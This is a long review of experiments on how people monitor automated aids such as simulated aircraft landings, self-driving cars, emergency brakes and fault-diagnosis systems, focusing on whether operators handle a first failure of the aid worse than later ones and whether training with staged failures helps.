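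The researchers wanted to know how often people show inattentional blindness, the failure to notice an unexpected object in plain view because attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999), many viewers counting basketball passes in a film did not notice a person in a gorilla suit. The term applies only if people can easily see the object when they look for it.

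| Participant's job | Missed the truck (first landing) | Missed the plane (second landing) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring full automation | 17 of 20 (85%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Steering, with automatic speed control | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Flying by hand | 15 of 20 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All | 42 of 60 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

By these figures, detection under full automation nearly quadrupled, from 3 people to 11, although it only doubled according to the abstract. Misses fell by about half. Eight people in that group missed the truck and saw the plane, and nobody did the reverse. Among those flying by hand, two improved and one got worse.

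Kennedy and colleagues attribute the difference to spare attention. People who only monitored had plenty to turn to the runway on the second landing, while novices flying by hand were already fully occupied. The workload ratings fit this account, since they rose from the first landing to the second under full automation and fell in the other two groups.

However, the automation never failed, since it flew both landings correctly and was not meant to detect trucks. Like most of the pooled pilot studies, this experiment measured how people respond to a second surprise, not to a second failure of an aid.

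### What else changed between the landings

The truck always came first and the plane second, so the plane may simply have been easier to see. Practice at flying probably mattered less, because everyone had already done three training runs with no vehicles near the runway.

The questions are a bigger problem. After the first landing, the researchers asked, "Did you see anything on or above the landing runway?" This told participants where to look, and on the next landing the plane appeared above the runway. Kennedy and colleagues intended the first round to influence the second, but the participants who improved may have done so because of the question. They had all missed the truck, and the screens had gone blank before any collision, so they had not knowingly met a surprise.

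The hand-flying group provides a rough check on whether the plane was easier to see. Its members met the same two events, but their misses fell by only 5 points, compared with 40 under full automation. If the easier target, practice and the hint helped both groups equally, something specific to full automation accounts for the other 35 points. With 20 people per group, that figure is uncertain by almost 30 points either way. It is also doubtful that both groups benefited equally, because a hint or an easier target doesn't help much if a person is too busy to look up.

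An experimenter could isolate the effect of an earlier failure by using two kinds of failure, A and B, and four groups:

| Group | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure A | Failure B |
| 2 | Failure B | Failure A |
| 3 | No failure | Failure A |
| 4 | No failure | Failure B |

The useful comparisons are all in the second run. Groups 2 and 3 would meet failure A at the same minute and after the same amount of practice, but only group 2 would have met a failure before. Groups 1 and 4 would provide the same comparison for failure B, so the result would not depend on which failure is easier to see. All four groups would answer the same questions after the first run, and the experimenter would point out the first failure to anyone who had missed it. Two further groups could meet the same failure twice, to measure how much people gain from knowing exactly what to look for.

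Even with this design, people who have met one staged emergency may expect the experimenter to stage another, and they would not have that expectation when driving to work. Several uneventful runs between the two failures might weaken this expectation.

The NASA experiment had only the equivalent of group 1.

### The second takeover is about a second faster

Researchers who study automated driving often repeat a failure with the same participant, usually to collect more data. In most of their experiments, the car signals the driver to take over because it has reached the limit of what it can handle.

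*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to intervene after a request, or after the hazard began if there was no request. In studies that compared a first takeover with a second, drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time. That equals the delay Mole and colleagues added to their model of silent steering failures, and is more than the 0.58 seconds drivers gained from receiving a request instead of none.

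Drivers were 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate a request, for instance because requests came at regular intervals or because the weather gave a clue. But this figure comes from five studies at most, and a driver who knows when a request will come knows more than one who has only had a request before. It is therefore weak evidence that expectation accounts for about half of the 1-second gain and practice for the rest.

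The second takeover often also repeated the scene of the first. Zhang and colleagues describe an analysis by Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) of six simulator experiments, in which repetition was one of the few significant predictors of takeover time. In all six experiments, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane, so a driver who met that scene again already knew what was wrong and how to get around it.

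The 1-second gain may understate or overstate the effect of surprise. The averages omit drivers who never responded, so they understate the effect if more drivers fail to respond the first time. But Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, perhaps because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat. Some of the extra time at a first takeover could therefore be caution rather than surprise. A faster response is also not always safer. Several studies found that drivers braked or steered quickly but hazardously when they had little time.

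One simulator study came closer to the four-group design. Some drivers got no preparation for takeover requests, while others got a description, practice, or both. All of them then faced two takeover situations. Preparation helped more in the first situation than in the second, which is consistent with a first-failure effect, because by the second situation the unprepared drivers had experience too. The unprepared drivers also trusted the automation most, before and after using it.

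Most experiments on takeover requests have included some such preparation, which may hide a first-failure effect. The same problem arises with silent failures. *From Awareness to Intent*, a 2026 simulator study, compares displays meant to help drivers deal with silent failures. Every participant met a practice failure before the experiment and six more during it. The simulator also paused whenever it detected a takeover, so drivers could quickly learn that they had been right to intervene. This is a sensible way to compare displays because it evens out differences in what drivers already know, but it also means that the results contain no first failures.

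### Brakes that had missed before

Unlike a conspicuous takeover request, an automatic emergency brake that misses an obstacle gives the driver no signal. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in a car with such brakes, which they had to monitor. For some drivers the brakes missed some hazards, for others they worked perfectly, and for others they reacted to hazards that were not there. Drivers whose brakes were prone to misses were more vigilant and did better in a later, potentially fatal failure.

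An earlier simulator experiment had a similar result. Drivers had nine encounters with the braking system before it failed to detect a pedestrian. Those who had learned to expect misses avoided the pedestrian better than those whose system had worked perfectly or given false alarms.

The result for false alarms is more informative. Those drivers had also seen the system fail and knew it was imperfect, but this did not prepare them as well for a miss. Mahr et al. (2010) describe why the two kinds of error may have different effects. Operators rely less on an aid that often misses and examine the raw data more closely, whereas frequent false alarms lead them to respond to alerts more slowly or disregard them. A driver who has become sceptical of the brakes' alarms has no particular reason to watch for pedestrians that the system fails to detect. Under the rule that sorts failures by order,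 the final miss was a gray swan for both groups, although only one of them had reason to anticipate it.

The two braking experiments come closer than the NASA one to isolating the effect of what people expect from an aid, because they compared how groups with different histories handled the same critical failure. Their main weakness is that drivers whose brakes had missed hazards had probably also practised avoiding hazards themselves, so they could have done better because they were watching for a miss, because they were readier to brake, or both. These drivers had also experienced misses often enough to regard them as normal, so the experiments do not show how much a single rare miss would help. The 2020 experiment was also small, with about 16 drivers for each kind of braking system if the groups were equal.

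### A first failure of the wrong kind

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track in a car that steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag about 3 seconds ahead. The test car braked by itself in the first of three experiments, but in the other two, 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves.

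The 16 drivers in the second experiment faced another failure first. After 15 minutes, their car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

The third experiment had no drift, and 8 of the 30 drivers (27%) who encountered the same bag hit it. Among drivers who had already experienced the drift, 31% hit it, so the earlier failure had no visible benefit. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and drivers in the third experiment had received half an hour of training on the car's limitations, including its inability to detect objects on the road. If the training helped, it could have hidden a benefit of the drift.

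When the car drifted and the driver did nothing, it steered back into its lane after 8 to 18 seconds. The six drivers who let it drift may have wrongly taken this as evidence that the car corrects its own errors.

Victor and colleagues offer two other explanations. Experience with one type of conflict may not carry over to another, or trust may have recovered in the 15 minutes between the two events. The second explanation fits the findings of *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), in which trust in an automated car fell after a takeover or malfunction and recovered during error-free driving. Drivers given transparent information about the system beforehand did not show this temporary fall, perhaps because the event surprised them less. The length of the error-free period between two failures may therefore matter as much as their order, and an experimenter who runs them close together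 will probably overestimate the benefit of having experienced the first.

DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a similar sequence with a longer list of distractions. DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden put 49 people in a car they believed was highly automated, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick. The participants could read or write emails, as drivers may at this level of automation.

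After several uneventful laps, the car prompted participants to take over, with either a message about a sensor malfunction or no apparent reason. They then spent about 44% of their time monitoring the drive, up from 35%. A few minutes later, the car drifted into the oncoming lane without warning. Nobody took over safely in time. Six took over late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 took over too late or not at all.

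The request changed where people looked, but they still spent more than half their time on other things. They may also have learned from it to expect a request whenever the car needs help, which would leave them poorly prepared for a failure without one. Everyone in the study received a request before the drift, so we can't tell whether people without that experience would have done even worse. After the drift, monitoring rose again, to 54%.

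### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

The Volvo experiments also suggest that people can handle a first failure badly even when they are looking at the road. Of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 (28%) hit it, although reminders had kept most drivers' eyes on the road. All five who crashed in the second experiment looked at the road throughout the last 5 seconds. In the third, some drivers also received reminders to hold the wheel, and seven of the nine who crashed in that condition had their hands on it.

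The abstract describes all 21 as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle, but the detailed results show that some looked away. In the third experiment, about 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away from the road at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Inattention therefore probably contributed to some crashes, but it cannot explain the crashes of drivers who never looked away.

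Victor and colleagues argue that these drivers were paying attention but wrongly expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One of them recalled, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." This differs from inattentional blindness, in which the person does not notice the object at all. The N-SEEV model, which treats looking as noticing, could not have predicted these crashes. An earlier failure can therefore help by making people look at the road more or by correcting what they believe the aid will do, and the drivers who watched the bag approach needed that correction.

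The evidence for wrong predictions comes largely from drivers' later reports. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. But someone who has just hit an obstacle has a motive to say the car seemed trustworthy. Some drivers reasoned that hitting the target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. So taking part in an experiment can make people less careful as well as more suspicious.

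Drivers who realised they needed to act sometimes crashed anyway. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised it too late to do anything, and three said they had realised it early. In related test-track research, drivers of an automated car received a request to take over before the same kind of event, and none crashed.

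## Wrong advice and missing advice on the first failure

In the driving experiments, the brakes failed to respond to an obstacle that the driver could see. An aid that gives advice can fail either by giving none or by giving wrong advice. The most direct comparison of these two failures comes from process-control simulations, in which people supervise a mostly automated plant.

### A spacecraft cabin and its diagnostic aid

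AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule, which automatically keeps five cabin conditions, such as oxygen, pressure and temperature, within a target range until a fault occurs. The version that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* has nine possible faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including leaking valves, blocked valves and defective sensors. When one occurs, a master alarm comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected supply by hand. If the choice was right, the alarm light then turns green; otherwise it stays red and the operator has to try again.

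The diagnostic aid names the fault as soon as the alarm comes on. The operator can check this diagnosis against the raw readings, which include tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the most complex faults, the operator also has to adjust the system and see how it responds. Operators also have two small jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears.

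Researchers record whether the operator's first repair order was right, how long the correct order took, and how long the oxygen was outside its target range. Readings are hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the mouse log shows which ones the operator opened. Manzey and colleagues compared the opened readings with a list of those needed for each fault, which gave them a standard for how much checking was warranted. Most studies of complacency lack such a standard.

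### An aid that disappears and an aid that misleads

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, used a process-control simulation to compare the two failures directly. Two groups worked through several trials with a perfect aid. The aid then failed unexpectedly, giving no advice to one group and wrong advice to the other. A third group never had an aid.

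While the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Its failure worsened all three. People whose advice was missing took longer and lost some accuracy, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency.

Some of the slowing occurs because operators who lose an aid have to do the work it was doing, which takes time even if they were never complacent. Studies therefore need a comparison group that never had the aid. Only performance worse than that group's is evidence of harm from having relied on the aid.

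Losing an aid can disrupt people's work even when the experimenter has asked them to pay attention. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) used instructions to make some participants feel more engaged and accountable than others. After several routine faults, the diagnostic aid failed just as a new fault occurred. This first failure significantly impaired fault diagnosis and management, and which instructions people had received made comparatively little difference. The instructions in the 2023 air traffic experiment worked better, possibly because they told people when the aid was less reliable.

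### Why earlier comparisons were hard to interpret

Research on alarms had already found that false alarms do more harm than misses to the way people work with an aid. The experiments with video feeds showed that people overlook misses more often, but noticing an error is different from continuing to use the aid sensibly. The alarm research suggested that wrong advice might also be worse than missing advice, but according to Wickens and colleagues, earlier comparisons of the two had confounded the type of error with how much people expected it.

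Suppose an aid gives no advice on ten trials and wrong advice on one. By the tenth trial without advice, participants know what missing advice means and have practised diagnosing faults by themselves, but the wrong advice still surprises them. Wrong advice would therefore look more harmful even if the two errors were equally harmful the first time. If the aid gave wrong advice ten times and no advice once, missing advice would look more harmful for the same reason.

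Repeating failures also changes what the experiment measures. After several false alarms, a participant may start to ignore the alarm, so the measured harm includes the effect of ignoring correct alarms. A single failure after a faultless run avoids both problems because neither group has seen an error before.

Because the 2015 experiment used a single failure, its result depends heavily on the particular wrong advice. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, describe that advice as incorrect but plausible. An absurd diagnosis would probably have misled fewer people. The experiment is good evidence that a believable error can be worse than no advice, but it does not show how large the difference typically is.

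### How much damage does the advice itself do?

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues allows a rough estimate. The researchers divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three used versions of an aid that handled different amounts of the repair. In the main part of the experiment, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and had warned them to check each diagnosis.

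Despite this warning, 18 of the 42 people with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The three versions did not differ significantly. Among people without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

| Situation | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Aid gives the right diagnosis | About 100% |
| No aid | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Aid gives the wrong diagnosis | At most 24 of 42 (57%) |

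Accuracy was at least 43 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice. Losing the aid's help accounts for about 7 of these points, since people without an aid still got 93% right. The wrong advice itself caused the other 36, although the groups were so small that this figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

Loss of skill does not convincingly explain the harm. After the wrong diagnosis, all the groups went back to working by hand, and those who had used an aid diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before getting it. They could still diagnose faults themselves, but many had not done so when the aid offered an answer.

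The share of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis seems to vary widely. Manzey and colleagues report 21% and 75% from two earlier studies that used essentially the same task. The 43% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a particular control room.

### Noticing a blank and noticing a mistake

Missing advice can signal a failure, because an operator used to seeing a diagnosis will notice an empty box. Sebok and colleagues built this idea into S-PRINT, a software tool that predicts how astronauts will cope when automation fails. The failure is obvious if a broken sensor's display goes blank or shows a large X. If the display keeps showing plausible but false data, S-PRINT applies an extra penalty that lengthens the predicted task time. This penalty suits missing advice better than wrong advice, because a person who accepts a wrong diagnosis may finish quickly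 and still be wrong.

An empty box indicates a failure only to an operator who knows that advice is due. In AutoCAMS, the master alarm normally indicates when advice is due. In an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the alarm also stayed silent, and 80% of participants who had only been warned about such misses overlooked the first one. Missing advice can therefore be as hard to notice as wrong advice, depending on whether anything the operator sees or hears differs from normal operation.

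Wrong advice usually looks and sounds exactly like right advice, so the operator can catch it only by checking, and even checking may not be enough. In the 2012 experiment, 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had skipped some of those readings.

Even if all 24 people who rejected the diagnosis had also made a full check, 11 of 35 full checks (31%) would have failed to prevent the error. This minimum failure rate is near the top of the 2% to 34% range in the visual search experiments described earlier.

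Manzey and colleagues argue that these 11 people looked at the readings without taking them in. They base this on the average time people spent on each reading. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis took as long as they had when the aid was right, which suggests that nothing struck them as odd. Those who rejected it took longer than usual, apparently because they had noticed something that did not fit, so their longer times do not show that slower checking would have helped. The readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis, and the unaided group's success shows that people with the same initial training could interpret them.

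Clicks and times cannot show whether a person failed to register a reading or registered it and decided to trust the aid. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked the participant which readings they had opened and how the values related to each other. The results suggest three routes to the error: checking too little, looking at a reading without taking it in, and seeing the contradiction but discounting it.

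It is less clear how common each route is. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about four in five of the participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully, compared with seven of 18 in the 2012 experiment.

Medical studies show a similar mixture. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people who verify more, for instance by looking up drug references, follow wrong computer advice less often, but that some still follow it after opening enough information to reveal the error. It also reports that countermeasures, including prompts to verify, have so far had little success. That would be expected if prompts get people to open the right page but not to think about what is on it.

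In some jobs, the operator can hardly avoid looking at the raw data. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

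These figures cover all 12 errors, so they do not measure the first one alone, but they suggest that wrong advice can mislead experts even when the evidence is in front of them. However, judging a mammogram is harder than comparing a few gauges, and a reader who is unsure about one may reasonably defer to a system that has been right ten times.

### Cues that mark the wrong object

A cue in a visual search is a simple form of advice. Instead of naming a fault, it marks the object that is probably the target. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use an old model of search to explain how much time this saves. Someone who inspects n similar objects one at a time, and stops at the target, needs on average

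search time = a + nT/2

Here T is the time to inspect an object and reject it, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. The searcher inspects about half of the objects on average. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same group, one type of perfect cue cut the search time from 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.29 seconds.

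Almost all of the remaining time is therefore a, which includes the time spent checking that the object is the target. A searcher who trusts the cue can save some of this time by checking less carefully, and this does no harm until the cue is wrong. A searcher who catches a wrong cue must then search unaided, which takes about 10 seconds. The incentives favour accepting the cue, much as they favour leaving a very reliable aid unchecked.

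In the 2023 experiment, 56 people looked for a target among 48 objects in a room. They searched either unaided or with a see-through headset that showed one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, or a picture of it. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture when they were right, but Warden and colleagues found greater automation bias with the most effective cue when it was wrong.

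*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* predicted that the arrow would be especially hard to resist because it seems to be part of the scene. The results only partly support this. In a preprint of the paper, all three wrong cues greatly reduced accuracy, but the arrow and the map had almost identical effects. The map stays at a fixed place on the display and is less like part of the scene, so the arrow's realism does not seem to have been the main problem. People may be more tempted to accept a cue about where to look than one about what to look for.

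The preprint also notes that participants can choose the wrong object without blindly following the cue. Those who distrust the cue have to rely on their own judgment, which can also be wrong. A fall in accuracy therefore does not directly measure how many people obeyed the cue.

About one cue in six was wrong, so most of these errors were gray swans. The experiment cannot show how people respond to the first wrong cue after a faultless run, but it shows that wrong cues can still do harm after people have had many chances to learn that they occur. Warden and colleagues cite a similar finding by Mifsud and colleagues, whose participants often failed to detect errors in a directional cue on a headset.

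They also describe research by Yeh and colleagues in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was 85% reliable. A cue on a headset helped more than one on a hand-held display when it was right, and did more harm when it marked the wrong object. The headset cue also made soldiers less likely to notice other dangerous targets that had no cue. Advice about those targets was missing, but nothing on the display showed this, because the soldiers still saw a cue as usual and it drew their attention elsewhere.

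### Displaying the aid's confidence

Wickens and colleagues conclude from the 2015 experiment that a decision aid should indicate when it is less confident, such as in an uncertain environment. Operators would then get some warning of wrong advice, as they do when advice is missing. The proposal is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, since the three groups received wrong advice, missing advice or no aid.

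In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens describes a review of 15 studies of transparency, meaning measures that help people understand what an aid is doing and why. These measures include explanations, training, displays of the raw data, and displays of the aid's confidence, such as "70% confident". Twelve of the studies found that transparency reduced the harm from a failure, and none found that it increased the harm. Because the review combines several measures, it doesn't show how much confidence displays contributed.

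Some evidence from a first failure supports showing operators the raw data. In his other 2021 talk, Wickens reports experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would put an aircraft in conflict with a third one. An ordinary radar display shows the traffic from above, which makes such an error hard to see when aircraft are climbing or descending. Half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights, and the first wrong recommendation did much less damage in this group. The side view let them see the error without the aid having to detect it.

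An aid that can estimate its own uncertainty could also withhold doubtful advice, so that the operator would get missing advice instead of wrong advice. The figures from Manzey and colleagues give a rough idea of when this would pay. Let w be the chance that a particular piece of advice is wrong. If operators are right 100% of the time with right advice and 57% with wrong advice, their expected accuracy is

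1 − 0.43w

Without advice their accuracy is 93%, so on these figures the aid should give none if w is above about one in six. But the 93% comes from people who had worked by hand throughout. Operators who had come to depend on the aid might do worse when it gave no advice. If their accuracy were 85%, even advice with a one in three chance of being wrong would be slightly better than none.

The assumption that operators will use a confidence display well has weaker support. In the phishing experiment described earlier, a statement of the system's overall reliability changed people's reported trust but not their behavior. A confidence rating for each case would be more specific, but it could still lead people to reject correct advice, an error that *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls disuse.

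The aid also has to show low confidence in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. This may be feasible if it fails mainly on hard problems. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on avoiding ship collisions, made the aid's advice wrong more often on harder problems because the researchers considered this highly plausible for real automation. Such an aid could lower its confidence when two ships would pass so close that the safer turn is hard to judge. Lowering confidence at the right time is more difficult in unfamiliar cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable machine-learning system may make a confident mistake on a new kind of input, which a busy clinician then does not question.

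A good confidence display could make such mistakes more surprising. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 50 are wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 40 of the wrong ones. A marked diagnosis is then wrong 40% of the time, and an unmarked one about 1.1% of the time. Under the scoring used earlier, the operator loses 1 point for each look and 50 for each missed failure, so a sensible operator checks only the marked diagnoses. Assuming every check succeeds, the operator loses 600 points this way, compared with 1,000 for checking everything. However, if each missed failure loses 1,000 points, an operator who checks only the marked diagnoses loses 10,100 and should go back to checking everything. That may be hard to keep up when about 99% of the unmarked diagnoses are right.

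## Training operators by letting the aid fail

Operators who have never seen an aid's confident diagnoses go wrong have little reason to keep checking them. One remedy is to let the aid fail during training in a simulator, where the failure does no harm. If operators handle a failure worse because it is their first, this training should help them handle a later one on the job. Wickens calls this inoculation. Experimenters can also use it to test the learning explanation, by exposing only some trainees to a failure.

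Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, which used AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system in which an aid raises an alarm and names the fault.

### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. They told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half, the alarm also stayed silent on two of the ten faults during practice, while the other half practised with an aid that made no mistakes. Trainees recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so those who overlooked a fault the alarm had missed found out about it.

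Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, but gave no alarm for the tenth and the thirteenth. The researchers counted a fault as overlooked if the participant had not responded by the time the system reached an extremely critical state. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Training | Overlooked the first missed alarm | Overlooked the second missed alarm |
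|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Warning and two missed alarms | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The top row shows a large first-failure effect in people who experienced the same kind of automation failure twice. The bottom row suggests that this was not simply because the second fault was easier to spot, since trainees who had already experienced missed alarms did not improve on it. The groups were very small, so the 62-point gap at the first missed alarm is uncertain by about 34 points either way, but even a gap of about 28 points would justify a few minutes of training.

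People who had met missed alarms in practice also checked more readings. In the two minutes before each fault, when all seemed well, they opened 19 a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. This extra checking may have helped them catch the silent fault, but those who caught the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. With 21 people, a real link could easily have gone undetected.

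### Practice helps against the failure practised

The fourteenth fault tested whether the lesson carried over to a different kind of failure. The alarm came on, but the aid named the wrong fault, and 74% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the others.

That comparison is imperfect because, by the fourteenth fault, the alarm had also failed twice for the group that had received only a warning. The first nine faults provide a better comparison, because only one group had experienced a failure by then. Over those faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. Missed alarms had taught people to monitor the system during quiet periods, but apparently nothing about how to respond when the aid gave them a diagnosis.

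Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had already tried the opposite training. Half of their participants met wrong diagnoses during practice, while the rest only heard that failures might occur, as Bahner and colleagues recount. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more when the aid was silent. Five of the 24 participants (about 21%) still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to Manzey and colleagues. Five errors are too few to tell whether the training prevented any, although it clearly changed how people checked.

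A later experiment with 45 participants supports the same conclusion after a longer delay. For three and a half hours, participants trained with an aid that was fully reliable, one that sometimes missed faults, or one that sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, they encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Their training may even have falsely reassured them, because whenever the aid reported a fault during training, it was right. The Berlin trainees who encountered missed alarms had also found the aid to be right whenever it reported a fault.

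These results seem to conflict with the "system-wide trust" that Foroughi and colleagues proposed after participants gave about the same attention to three displays of very different reliability. Bahner and colleagues mention another conflicting result, Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because someone can distrust the whole aid and still know only one way to act on that distrust. Operators can catch a fault the alarm missed by looking at the gauges when nothing seems wrong, but to catch a wrong diagnosis they have to open the right readings after the alarm. Foroughi's three displays all required the same kind of checking, so participants could more easily apply a general suspicion to all of them.

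The results also showed no sign of a generally complacent type of person. Participants who overlooked a missed alarm were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had checked diagnoses poorly all along, opening 49% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who did not follow it.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of each function the aid performs. That requires deciding which failures count as different. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a classification of automation errors to complement Skraaning and Jamieson's, which sorts errors by their visible symptoms to help trainers design scenarios. Visible symptoms are a reasonable place to start, because they determine what the operator has to look for. But trainers can't rehearse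 a failure that nobody has thought of, and the lack of carry-over suggests that practice with familiar failures may not prepare operators for one.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of an earlier failure. In it, 88 engineering students first learned to find faults by hand, and then received an aid that named each fault and repaired it once they confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a wrong one at the end of the session.

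Within each pair of groups, the final failure came after the same amount of work and the same number of correct diagnoses, so practice and fatigue should have been about equal. Participants didn't know when the session would end, because the researchers had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks but stopped after one or four. Participants were also unlikely to mistake a failure of the aid for a success, because the alarm in AutoCAMS stays red after a wrong repair.

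| Earlier wrong diagnosis? | Followed the final one after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed the final one after 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure of the aid cut the errors by more than three quarters. The evidence is good but not overwhelming. An exact test, which suits such small counts better than the researchers' chi-square test, gives a p-value of about .05, and the conclusion would have changed if two or three people had behaved differently.

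Everyone in this experiment had received the warning, so the difference shows the effect of adding experience to the warning. That should probably matter more than the exact percentages to a trainer who is considering replacing a simulator session with a paragraph in the manual.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that Manzey wrote with Parasuraman, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two of the 44 participants still followed the aid after seeing it fail in exactly the same way. But a manager who reads only the review's conclusion might abandon a form of training that seems to stop most of these errors.

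The number of correct diagnoses before the failure made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. If a long clean run lulls people, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have followed the wrong one more often than those who had seen five. Among people without an earlier failure, they did so half as often. That is probably chance, but the experiment offers no support for the idea that first failures get worse as the faultless run before them gets longer. (Twenty is not a long run by the standards of a real aid.)

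It is less clear how the earlier failure helped. In the two groups that worked for four blocks, people who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others opened 92.0%. A fault typically requires two to four readings, so the difference is about one extra reading for every six diagnoses. That seems small next to a 16-point drop in errors.

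Some of the benefit may have come from reading more attentively. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading and five had opened them all. Only one of those five could report the contradictory evidence correctly afterwards. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although they had just looked at a reading that was much lower. People who expect the aid to be right may misread a gauge as agreeing with it, and having seen the aid fail may make them read more carefully. This is a guess, because the people who had seen a failure made only two errors.

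### Trust recovers while checking holds steady

In the same experiment, participants rated their trust in the aid on a 10-point scale before each block and at the end of the session. The researchers hid the question among 18 about various parts of the system so that it would not reveal what they were studying.

Both four-block groups began with fairly high trust. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and then fell sharply at the final failure, to slightly below where it had started. In the other group, the early failure lowered trust sharply, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

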